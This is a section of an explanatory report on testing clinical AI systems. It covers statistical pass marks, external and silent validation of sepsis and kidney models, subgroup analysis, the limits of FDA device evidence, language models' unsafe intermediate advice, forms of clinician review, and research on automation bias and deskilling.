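A test of sensitivity needs enough ill patients to give a precise figure. If a site tests the AI on 100 ill patients and it finds 90, the measured sensitivity is 90%, but another 100 patients would probably have given a slightly different figure. The simplest measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100), or 3 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors either side of 90% gives a 95% confidence interval of 84% to 96%. This method works poorly when sensitivity is near 100%, so statisticians often prefer Wilson's method, which gives about 83% to 94% here.

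The programme could turn this into a pass mark by requiring the bottom of the interval to be above the clinician's 80%. The AI would pass if it detected 90 of 100 ill patients but fail if it detected 45 of 50, because the interval around the same 90% sensitivity would then start at 79%. Testing it on 100 ill patients would require screening about 10,000 people at a site where 1% are ill, and 50,000 at a site where 0.2% are ill.

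This pass mark treats the clinician's 80% as exactly known. A fairer test measures both on the same 100 ill patients. The strength of the evidence then depends on which patients each one misses. If the AI finds everyone the clinician finds and ten more, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. If the AI misses 10 patients and the clinician misses 20 different ones, a gap that large would appear about one time in ten even if the two were equally accurate, so the site would need to test more patients.

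The Epic Sepsis Model is the best-known system to fail external validation. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 38,455 hospitalisations after hundreds of American hospitals had installed it. Its AUC was 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. The model missed 67% of patients with sepsis and raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, as Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) recount in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*. Sepsis occurred in 7% of hospitalisations, so out of every 1,000 the model caught about 23 cases, missed 47 and raised 157 false alarms, which means about one alert in eight was correct.

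Part of the gap between the two AUCs came from different definitions of sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but objects that it identified sepsis from billing codes alone, which he calls imprecise and not what matters to patients. A hospital comparing its own result with a supplier's therefore has to check that both used the same definition of the illness.

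Results also varied between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites external AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies, each with a different alert threshold, and found an AUC of 0.65. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals in which the model did worse where sepsis was more common and where more patients had cancer or several illnesses at once. A cancer hospital could therefore have learned very little from one good validation elsewhere.

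Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can adjust using its own past records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. To compare them, they set the threshold at each so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
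|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold needed (scale of 0 to 100) | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 83% | 88% | 94% | 96% |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. MetroHealth had the best AUC, but a higher share of alerts was correct in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The thresholds differed so much that no hospital could safely copy another's. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases.

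Even the 60% overstates how many patients with sepsis the model flagged in time. On Epic's advice, the study ignored scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count was available. This left out patients who developed sepsis within that hour, who made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are included, the model flagged about 42 of every 100 patients with sepsis in time, although some of those it didn't flag in time may have been so visibly ill on arrival that nobody needed an alert.

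The new model is more accurate, but it hasn't yet been shown to benefit patients. Wong and colleagues didn't measure its effect on deaths, and they estimate that staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that develops within the next 12 hours. In August 2025, four years after the original model's poor results appeared, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using it, and 95 had moved to the new one.

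The alerts were live during this study, which may have made the model look more accurate than it was. The study's definition of sepsis depended on clinicians ordering cultures and antibiotics, and an alert can prompt those orders. The sepsis rate didn't change after the new version arrived, so the effect was probably small. Running both versions silently would have avoided the problem, but the hospitals relied on the alerts for patient care and couldn't switch them off.

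### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system runs on current patients while its output stays hidden from the staff treating them. This can reveal faults that tests on old records miss. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes such a fault in an AI built at a children's hospital in Toronto, which reads ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys and predicts which kidneys have an obstruction that will need surgery. Its AUC was 0.90 on images held back from its original dataset, but 0.50 in a silent trial on 523 kidneys. The AI flagged every kidney, so its sensitivity was 100% and its specificity zero.

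The team compared the old and new patients and found that the new ones were younger and that more of their obstructed kidneys were on the right side. Giving the AI each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUC only to 0.51. The team then noticed that the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEG raised the AUC to about 0.85. Testing the AI only on old images could not have revealed this problem, because they were all JPEGs.

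By then the team had used the silent trial to repair the AI, so 0.85 was no longer an independent result. The team then retrained the AI and ran a second silent trial on 711 new kidneys, where the AUC was about 0.91. Clinicians had asked for a threshold aimed at 90% sensitivity because a missed obstruction would be especially harmful. At that threshold the AI found 97% of obstructed kidneys and cleared 54% of the unobstructed ones. A hospital that changes a system after a failed test should test it again on new patients.

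Silent trials also let a hospital check its thresholds and count alerts before anyone has to respond to them. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a British service that first ran its AI silently and used the results to choose settings and prepare its safety documents.

When the AI's output is hidden, someone it flags but the clinician clears usually gets no further test, so the trial may record a false alarm when the AI was right. In the invented programme, this could make the AI look no better than the clinician, because nobody follows up the ten extra ill people it finds. The programme would have to test a sample of the people flagged only by the AI, or wait to see who falls ill, as the British mammography team did for 39 months. It should also decide beforehand whether anyone will step in if the hidden output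 suggests that a patient is in danger.

A silent trial can't show what clinicians will do once they see the output, and a clinician working with AI may perform better or worse than either alone. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a 2026 review, notes that teams use different terms for silent trials, report them in different ways and have no formal guidance to follow, so the name guarantees little. A hospital buying a system that has "passed a silent trial" should ask how many ill patients it included, how the team established who was ill, and whether anyone changed the system afterwards.

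### Subgroup analysis

A system can perform well on average and still serve one group of patients badly. Suppose 20 of the 100 ill people in the invented programme belong to a minority group. The AI finds 76 of the other 80 (95%) but only 14 of these 20 (70%). Overall it still finds 90, and it passes every test so far. But if the clinician finds 80% of ill people in both groups, the AI does worse than the clinician for the minority group.

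Subgroup analysis calculates sensitivity and specificity separately for each group, but small groups give imprecise estimates. If the AI finds 14 of 20 cases in one group, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 48% to 85%. The programme could then be fairly sure that the AI does worse in this group than in the other, but not that it does worse than the clinician. With so few cases, the programme could not reliably detect smaller differences. If it tests enough groups, one will also look bad by chance, so it should choose the groups before seeing the results.

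Small groups can look safe for the same reason. Kwong and colleagues report 100% sensitivity for girls in their second silent trial, with a 95% interval from 100% to 100%, and conclude that the results for each group support the AI's safety. But the trial included only six obstructed kidneys in girls, and although the system found all six, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 61%. Among children with both kidneys swollen, the reported 100% comes from one obstructed kidney. A hospital should insist on seeing the number of ill patients in each group next to the percentage.

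For the new sepsis model, Wong and colleagues compared results by age, sex, race and ethnicity. Accuracy varied with how common sepsis was in each group. Beyond that, they found no sign that the model performed disproportionately badly for any group. Few products have had even this much testing. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI* examined 545 validation studies of radiology products, and only 77 gave both the number of patients in a demographic group and the results for that group.

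### Trials that measure what happens to patients

External validation and silent trials measure whether the AI's output is right, but patients benefit only if somebody acts on it and the action helps. *AI as an intervention* argues that hospitals should judge AI like any other intervention, by its effect on patient outcomes. The strongest test is a randomised trial comparing care with and without AI. If outcomes differ by more than chance can explain, the difference must come from the AI and the way staff use it.

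Such trials can be enormous. Suppose that in the invented programme, 20 of the 100 ill people die when a clinician screens alone, and that early treatment saves one of the ten extra people the AI finds. Deaths would fall from 20 to 19 per 10,000 people screened. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a trial would need about three million people in each group.

Researchers therefore often measure something that happens sooner or more often and that should lead to the outcome they care about. The Swedish MASAI trial, for example, counted cancers that appeared between screening rounds. This count is much closer to what matters than sensitivity is, because screening failed to catch these cancers. But it still doesn't measure deaths, and some of the extra cancers a more sensitive system finds might never have harmed the woman.

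A trial also tests only one version of the software, set to one threshold and used by staff with a particular amount of time and training. A hospital that uses the same software differently can't count on the same benefit. It still needs its own silent trial, and performance can change again after launch.

### How well suppliers have tested the devices on sale

Few devices come with evidence of this kind. Abulibdeh and colleagues examined all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA, the American regulator, had authorised by December 2025. They could link 34 to a registered trial, and only three to a trial whose main measure was an outcome that matters to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to live normally. Most of the 34 trials measured accuracy or something similar, and nine had fewer than 100 participants.

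The title of their paper claims more than their method can support. They found trials mainly through registration numbers in the FDA's device summaries, an approach that could easily miss trials run by universities or health services. Of the 34 trials they found, 32 had an industry sponsor. In radiology, they found outcome trials for just three of 1,059 devices. The true number is probably higher, though nothing suggests that it is a large share.

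Even basic information about accuracy is often missing. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* looked at 691 public summaries and found that 47% didn't give the study design and 53% didn't give the number of participants. Six described a randomised trial. Among the summaries that gave a number of participants, the median was 300. A random sample of 300 people from the invented programme would include about three who were ill. Suppliers can add extra ill patients to get a decent estimate of sensitivity, but the positive predictive value from such a study will be far higher than it would be in screening.

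A hospital can't judge testing that a supplier hasn't reported, even if the supplier did it. Missing information may also be a warning sign. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices and found that manufacturers had recalled 2.6% of those with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one and 7.2% of those whose documents didn't make clear whether there was one.

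That threefold difference shrinks when the analysis accounts for other features. Software built into a physical device was much more likely to be recalled than standalone software (12.1% compared with 2.1%), regardless of the evidence behind it. For an otherwise typical device, Ren and colleagues estimate a 3.7% chance of recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one, but the uncertainty around both figures is far larger than the gap between them. With only 43 recalls, the study can't establish that better testing prevents them.

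Averages also hide big differences between products that do the same job, so a buyer has to check the individual product. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* compared the published evidence for AI that reads images of the eye. LumineticsCore, which screens for diabetic eye disease, had a randomised trial and validation in several countries. OphtAI had only studies of past images and no external validation, and the review found no published evidence for DeepDee.

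### When a correct diagnosis hides unsafe steps

Sensitivity and specificity suit a system that answers one yes-or-no question per patient. A language model that advises on a hospital stay makes a series of recommendations about tests, treatments and discharge. It can reach the right diagnosis and still have given dangerous advice along the way.

In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens. They used 96 admissions to the heart department of a Chinese teaching hospital, 96 similar admissions from the American database MIMIC-IV, and 108 teaching cases from the public collection ASCENT. They replayed each case in stages. At each stage, a language model received only the evidence clinicians could have had by then, without their opinions, and had to recommend what to do next. At the last stage, it also gave a final diagnosis.

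Three people with clinical backgrounds then rated each decision in a sample of 300 of these replays for the harm that could follow if staff carried out the advice or left out something the model had failed to recommend. Senior physicians settled the large disagreements. A decision counted as potentially unsafe if the possible harm was moderate or severe.

| Cases | Acceptable final diagnoses reached through at least one potentially unsafe decision | 95% interval |
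|---|---|---|
| Chinese hospital | 55.2% | 42.9–66.9% |
| MIMIC-IV | 76.2% | 59.5–87.5% |
| ASCENT | 39.6% | 25.8–55.3% |

The most common failure in the Chinese cases was leaving out an urgent action, and the second most common was settling on a diagnosis too early. The last decision before discharge was potentially unsafe 29% of the time, compared with 23% for the first decision at admission.

The rows of the table aren't directly comparable. A longer stay gives a model more chances to go wrong, and the ASCENT cases are short. The rows also cover different sets of models. Data rules kept OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol off the American records, so the team ran it only on the Chinese cases. There it reached an acceptable diagnosis 91.6% of the time, and 35.2% of those diagnoses came after a potentially unsafe decision, compared with 55.2% for all the models together. Ranking models by their final diagnoses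 could also mislead a buyer. Google's Gemma-3-27B got more diagnoses right than DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but its correct diagnoses more often followed a potentially unsafe decision.

The audit also tested what happens when someone corrects a model after its first error. Telling the model only to reconsider resolved the error in 24.8% of cases, while explaining the problem and the right action resolved 73.6%. But the model made a new, unrelated and potentially unsafe decision within two stages in 30.2% of cases with an explanation, compared with 19.7% without one. Chen and colleagues suggest that models keep applying a correction after new evidence has made it outdated. A test would have to continue after the model fixes its first mistake to detect these later errors.

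These percentages are less reliable than a count of missed cancers, because clinicians disagree about what is unsafe. When ten of them rated the same 50 errors in a pilot, their agreement on whether the potential harm was at least moderate scored 0.16, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using another language model as the judge does not solve this problem. In the audit, the model judge classified 50% of decisions as potentially unsafe, compared with 23.5% based on the clinicians' ratings.

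The audit also didn't rate the decisions of the patients' own doctors, so it doesn't show whether the models were more dangerous than ordinary care. Doctors, too, leave out urgent actions and settle on a diagnosis too early. A hospital considering such a system could replay its own past admissions in the same way, have clinicians rate the model's and the doctors' decisions without knowing which is which, and base the pass mark on the doctors' ratings.

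## Choosing a form of clinician review and testing whether it catches errors

Even an accurate AI makes mistakes, and patients who ask for a doctor in charge expect the doctor to catch them. Whether the doctor does depends partly on how the hospital arranges the review. A clinician who already knows the AI's answer may read a scan differently, and one who sees only the cases the AI flags can't find the ones it missed.

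### Four forms of review

A clinician can judge the patient before seeing the AI's result, or see the result from the start. Alternatively, the AI can draft a report or treatment plan, for example, for the clinician to approve or correct. Reviewing only selected cases, usually those the AI flags or classifies with low confidence, takes the least clinician time. The table applies each form to the invented screening programme, where the AI flags 585 of 10,000 people.

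| Form of review | Workload | What the clinician sees | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician judges first | 10,000 full readings, plus a second look wherever the AI differs | The patient's file, then the AI's result | The AI repeats the clinician's mistake, and the clinician becomes surer of it |
| Clinician sees the AI first | 10,000 readings, perhaps slightly faster | The file and the AI's result together | The clinician accepts a wrong answer |
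| Clinician approves a draft | 10,000 drafts, each quicker than a full reading | The finished text, and the evidence only if they open it | The clinician signs without checking, or doesn't notice what the draft leaves out |
| Clinician reviews selected cases | 585 readings, if the AI's flags decide the selection | The flagged files only | Nobody looks at the 10 ill people the AI missed |

MASAI showed radiologists the AI's marks from the start, while the Kenyan clinical officers begin with their own assessment.

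Seeing the AI's opinion first may save less time than a manager would hope. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians up to six written cases to diagnose with a customised version of GPT-4, randomly assigning them to see its opinion before or after forming their own. Cases took an average of 631 seconds in the AI-first group and 688 in the physician-first group, a difference that could be due to chance. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from gave the AI-first group 85% and the physician-first group 82%, a difference that could also be due to chance. The physician-first group had scored 75% before seeing the AI's opinion. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher than the physician-first group, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

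This supports showing the AI's answer first, but only if the AI is usually right. The GPT-4 system scored 87% on its own (90% in the paper's abstract), so physicians generally gained by following it. Everett and colleagues did not plant errors to test which group would better resist a bad answer.

They also found a flaw in the physician-first order. Physicians pasted their own answers into the system along with the case, and the AI appeared from the transcripts to borrow from them, even though the researchers had told it to analyse the case independently first. A hospital that wants two independent opinions has to keep the clinician's answer out of the AI's input.

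Even an AI that reaches its answer independently can make a clinician's mistake worse by agreeing with it. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour. When the AI's estimate matched a pathologist's mistaken one, it reinforced the mistake, an effect the researchers call false confirmation. Surprisingly, time pressure weakened the effect.

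Approving a draft is also difficult because nothing on the screen marks an omission. When Chen and colleagues audited language models on cases from a Chinese hospital, the most common failure was leaving out an urgent action. A clinician could confirm that every sentence of such a draft is true and still miss the urgent action. Writing down the urgent actions before opening the draft would help, but it would take some of the time the draft was meant to save.

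### What a review does to the numbers

Suppose a clinician in the invented programme reviews all 10,000 people, can see the AI's result for each, and always makes the final decision. The clinician catches 3 of the 10 ill people the AI missed but wrongly clears 5 of the 90 it correctly flagged, so the programme finds 90 + 3 − 5 = 88 ill people. The clinician also clears 300 of the AI's 495 false alarms, which leaves 195.

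| Invented figures: 10,000 screened, 100 ill | Ill people found | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Files the clinician reads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 90 | 495 | 15% | 0 |
| Clinician alone | 80 | 396 | 17% | 10,000 |
| Clinician reviews everyone | 88 | 195 | 31% | 10,000 |
| Clinician reviews only the AI's flags | 85 | 195 | 30% | 585 |
| Clinician accepts every AI result | 90 | 495 | 15% | 10,000 |

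With the review, the hospital misses two more ill people but gives 300 fewer healthy people a false alarm. A hospital willing to accept up to 20 false alarms for each extra illness found should keep the review, because it avoids 150 false alarms for each additional illness missed. But the review would not serve a hospital that introduced it to catch missed illness, because more ill people go home undiagnosed.

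Reviewing only the flagged people takes about 6% of the work of reviewing everyone and finds three fewer ill people. To find those three, the clinician has to read the 9,415 files the AI cleared, or more than 3,000 files for each additional ill person found. The table assumes that this extra reading causes no new false alarms. If the clinician wrongly flagged even 1% of the 9,405 healthy people in that group, there would be 94 more false alarms.

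The last row describes a clinician who opens every file and always agrees with the AI. The hospital pays for 10,000 reviews and gets the same results as it would from the AI alone, yet its records show a completed review for every patient. The hospital therefore can't tell from the number of completed reviews whether they catch errors.

In trials with language models, clinicians using the AI often haven't scored higher than the AI alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that physicians using GPT-4 also did not outperform GPT-4 alone in a later trial on treatment decisions.

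A written case makes the AI look better than it would in practice, because someone has already examined the patient and decided what to write down. With a real patient, the clinician does that work and can notice errors in the file.

### How clinicians respond to wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) draws on research in aviation and monitoring tasks to explain that automation bias leads people both to overlook problems an automated system fails to flag and to act on its incorrect advice. In the invented programme, the first error would leave the AI's 10 misses undiscovered, and the second would lead clinicians to accept its 495 false alarms.

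The best-known medical experiment dates from 2023. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. They made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong. Sánchez gives the share of mammograms that each group rated correctly:

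| Radiologists | When the suggestion was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even very experienced radiologists got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones, not with no suggestion. Right suggestions probably helped, so the gap overstates the harm from wrong ones. Sánchez also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the experiment measured how radiologists respond to what they think is AI advice, not how they work with a real product.

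Wrong advice may mislead clinicians whether it comes from an AI or a person. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made clinicians less accurate under either label. A hospital that replaced its AI with a colleague's opinion would therefore still need to guard against errors in that opinion.

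Counting how often clinicians agree with wrong AI predictions can overstate automation bias unless their diagnoses without AI are also checked. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI showed pathologists a wrong prediction 120 times, and their final diagnosis matched it 93 times (77.5%). The same pathologists also diagnosed the cases without AI, and in 81 of those 93 they were wrong then too. Only 12 diagnoses went from right to wrong.

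The pathologists were right without the AI in at most 39 of the 120 cases, so the 12 correct diagnoses they lost because of its wrong predictions are still a large share, at least 30%.

Automation bias also appears outside experiments. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of software that reads heart tracings, in which clinicians accepted a wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. In 10%, the error led to unnecessary drugs to control the rhythm or prevent clots.

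Language models add a difficulty because they present their advice as fluent argument. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted serious errors in three of the six recommendations.

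The physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given some with planted errors scored 73.3%. The first group's first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for the second. These averages understate the effect of the errors, because half of the second group's recommendations were error-free. If both groups did equally well on those cases, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy by about 29 percentage points in the cases that contained them. Using the advice was optional, and only about 70% of the physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

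Clinicians' willingness to follow AI also makes good advice valuable. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* summarises a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which correct AI support raised the chance of a right decision tenfold, while incorrect support lowered accuracy below what people achieved without AI. Telling clinicians to distrust the software would reduce both the harm and the benefit, whereas a hospital wants them to distrust it when it is wrong.

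*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* provides some reassuring evidence from live care. In this randomised trial, researchers tried to tell from physicians' notes whether a chatbot had assisted the consultation, and did barely better than guessing, so the physicians evidently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments wholesale. But the comparison doesn't separate out the cases where the chatbot was wrong, so a few harmful errors could have gone unnoticed among many ordinary notes.

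### What reduces automation bias

**Explanations** should help clinicians spot flaws in an AI's reasoning. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, with 101 American radiologists and 20 difficult cases. Some radiologists worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of its five most likely diagnoses with reasons, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Those who saw the step-by-step reasoning did best, scoring 12.2 points higher than those without AI and 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain diagnosis.

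Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct the model's errors, but their figures on wrong advice don't support this well. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the AI 30.4% of the time with step-by-step reasoning and 30.6% with the plain diagnosis. When the AI listed five possible diagnoses, they accepted its wrong first choice 80% of the time.

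Part of the benefit probably came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all versions of the AI were right or all were wrong, the reasoning no longer had a significant effect. In a 2023 experiment by Sarah Jabbour and other researchers, which *AI Consilium* summarises, biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and showing them a visual explanation did not remove the harm.

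**Confidence displays** have more support, from a single trial. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and again planted serious errors in three. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, which three other language models supplied and which appeared with a red, amber or green light. This group scored 7.6 points higher than physicians who saw only the recommendations (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

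The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it can't show which of them helped. The planted errors may also have made the traffic light look better than it would in practice. Other language models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted more easily than one caused by a knowledge gap that all such models share. If the light is green for an error of the second kind, a clinician could trust the wrong answer more.

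**Withholding doubtful output** is a more drastic option, in which the software hides predictions that are likely to be wrong and leaves the decision to the clinician. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 259 American clinicians. They were given written cases of patients who couldn't breathe properly because of pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease or some combination. Each clinician treated three patients alone and then six with AI predictions. One group saw every prediction. For the other, the software replaced predictions likely to be wrong with a message saying that it deferred to the clinician. The table covers only the predictions marked for hiding, about 89% of which were wrong.

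| | Clinician alone | AI prediction shown | AI prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Conditions that needed treatment but didn't get it | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Treatments given for a condition the patient didn't have | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Hiding the wrong predictions prevented the unnecessary treatments but not the missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken the absence of a prediction as a sign that the patient didn't have the condition, even though each had ticked a box confirming that it didn't mean this. Jabbour and colleagues point out that a missed treatment may do these patients more harm than an unnecessary one.

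A real system would also hide fewer of its errors. The researchers knew the right answers and used them to decide what to hide, while a hospital's software would have to estimate which of its outputs were wrong. Everyone treated their unaided cases first, so tiredness may account for some of the decline in both groups.

**Training** is hard to judge because these studies didn't compare trained clinicians with untrained ones. The 44 physicians in Pakistan had all completed 20 hours of training on how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically, and the planted errors still misled them. Untrained physicians might have done worse, but 20 hours wasn't enough to prevent this. Most clinicians have had less, since only a fifth of those in the Gallup survey had received any formal training on AI.

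Knowing that relying too much on AI is dangerous doesn't seem to be enough either, because noticing when it is happening is harder. In *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026), 79% of the 57 emergency and intensive care clinicians surveyed agreed that relying too much on AI puts patients at risk. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (Hayden, Blanco and colleagues, 2026), 185 medical students heard a lecture on the limits of AI, then diagnosed a case before and after using a chatbot. The chatbot improved the diagnoses of 65 students and worsened those of 26. Both groups reported more influence from the chatbot than the other students did, so they noticed the influence but apparently couldn't tell whether it was good or bad.

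**An independent first judgement**, which clinician-first review requires before clinicians see the AI's answer, doesn't stop them from abandoning right answers. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries answered 16 questions each. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers but replaced 23 right ones with wrong ones.

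When physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer 64.6% of the time, abandoning about a third of their right answers, much as in the trial with pathologists. Physicians who saw no support for the AI's wrong answer in its sources kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source supported it did so in only 8 of 23. Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive sources at random, and misleading ones may have come with harder questions. Still, a hospital shouldn't assume that adding citations makes an AI safer.

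Recording a first judgement also lets the hospital count what the AI changed. Without the physicians' first answers, Chanda and colleagues would have seen only the final 82.6% and missed the 23 right answers that were lost.

### Whether using AI erodes clinicians' skill

To catch the AI's errors, a clinician must be able to do the task well without it. Sánchez describes a 2025 study of Polish colonoscopy centres that had introduced AI to point out growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced the software and 22.4% afterwards. One would expect a fall like this if the doctors had come to depend on the software.

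The study was observational and compared two periods, so anything else that changed at the centres, such as the mix of patients or the workload, could explain part of the fall. Ruling this out would require checking whether detection rates also fell over the same months at centres without AI. A lower rate also doesn't necessarily mean that doctors have lost skill. Doctors who are used to a prompt might concentrate less when it's off, and recover after a few weeks without it.

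In the Norwegian study *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect and didn't find it. The study covered 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in three periods: before they used AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

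| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the inexperienced doctors did about as well after AI as before it. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed at any stage.

The Norwegian result is too imprecise to refute the Polish one. For the experienced doctors, the 95% interval runs from a small improvement to a drop of about five points, nearly as large as the six-point drop in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had also gained around two years of practice by the last phase and should have improved anyway, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of the seven did only 14 to 25 examinations in that phase. The doctors had each used AI for between 69 and 312 examinations, far fewer than they would do over several years.

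This study has the same basic weakness as the Polish one. It had no comparison group, and every doctor went through the phases in the same order. Until there is a longer study with a comparison group, a hospital can protect itself by having clinicians do some work without AI and recording how well they do. In the invented programme, a clinician whose unaided sensitivity fell from 80% to 70% would be a worse reviewer, but the AI's own test results would not show the decline.

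### Planting errors to test the reviewers

A hospital can measure how many errors its own reviewers catch by showing them simulated cases with wrong AI output. The hospital loads the files of past patients whose diagnosis is certain into a copy of the software that is disconnected from live records, and mixes wrong outputs with right ones. The reviewers work as they normally would, but their decisions can't affect anyone's care.

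Suppose the invented programme plants 50 errors and its reviewers catch 40, or 80%. Wilson's method, which Darla and colleagues also prefer for small samples, gives a 95% interval in two steps, using 1.96² ≈ 3.84:

1. The middle of the interval is (0.8 + 3.84 ÷ 100) ÷ (1 + 3.84 ÷ 50), or about 0.78.
2. The distance to either end is 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 50 + 3.84 ÷ 10,000) ÷ (1 + 3.84 ÷ 50), or about 0.11.

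The reviewers' true catch rate could therefore plausibly be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. To be confident that reviewers catch at least 80% of errors, the programme would need them to find 46 of the 50. Planting more errors gives a more precise estimate. If reviewers caught 160 of 200, the range would narrow to between 74% and 85%. The calculation assumes that each error is caught or missed independently of the others, so the range will be too narrow if one careless reviewer is responsible for most of the misses.

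The total can also hide poor detection of one kind of error. If 35 of the planted errors were false alarms and 15 were missed illnesses, the reviewers could reach 40 by catching 33 false alarms and only 7 missed illnesses. The programme should set a separate pass mark for each kind of error.

The test also has to count how often reviewers reject correct outputs, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch all 50 errors but be useless. Some clinicians should judge the same files without AI output, because the pathologists' trial showed how many apparent failures of review were cases the clinicians got wrong even without it.

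Reviewers will probably do better in the test than in real work. In the invented programme, the AI misses one ill person for roughly every 940 people it clears. A test with 50 planted misses at that rate would need about 47,000 files, so in practice the programme has to plant them far more often. Reviewers who see an error every few minutes may stay more alert than reviewers who see one a month. Spreading the test files over several weeks of training sessions would help a little.

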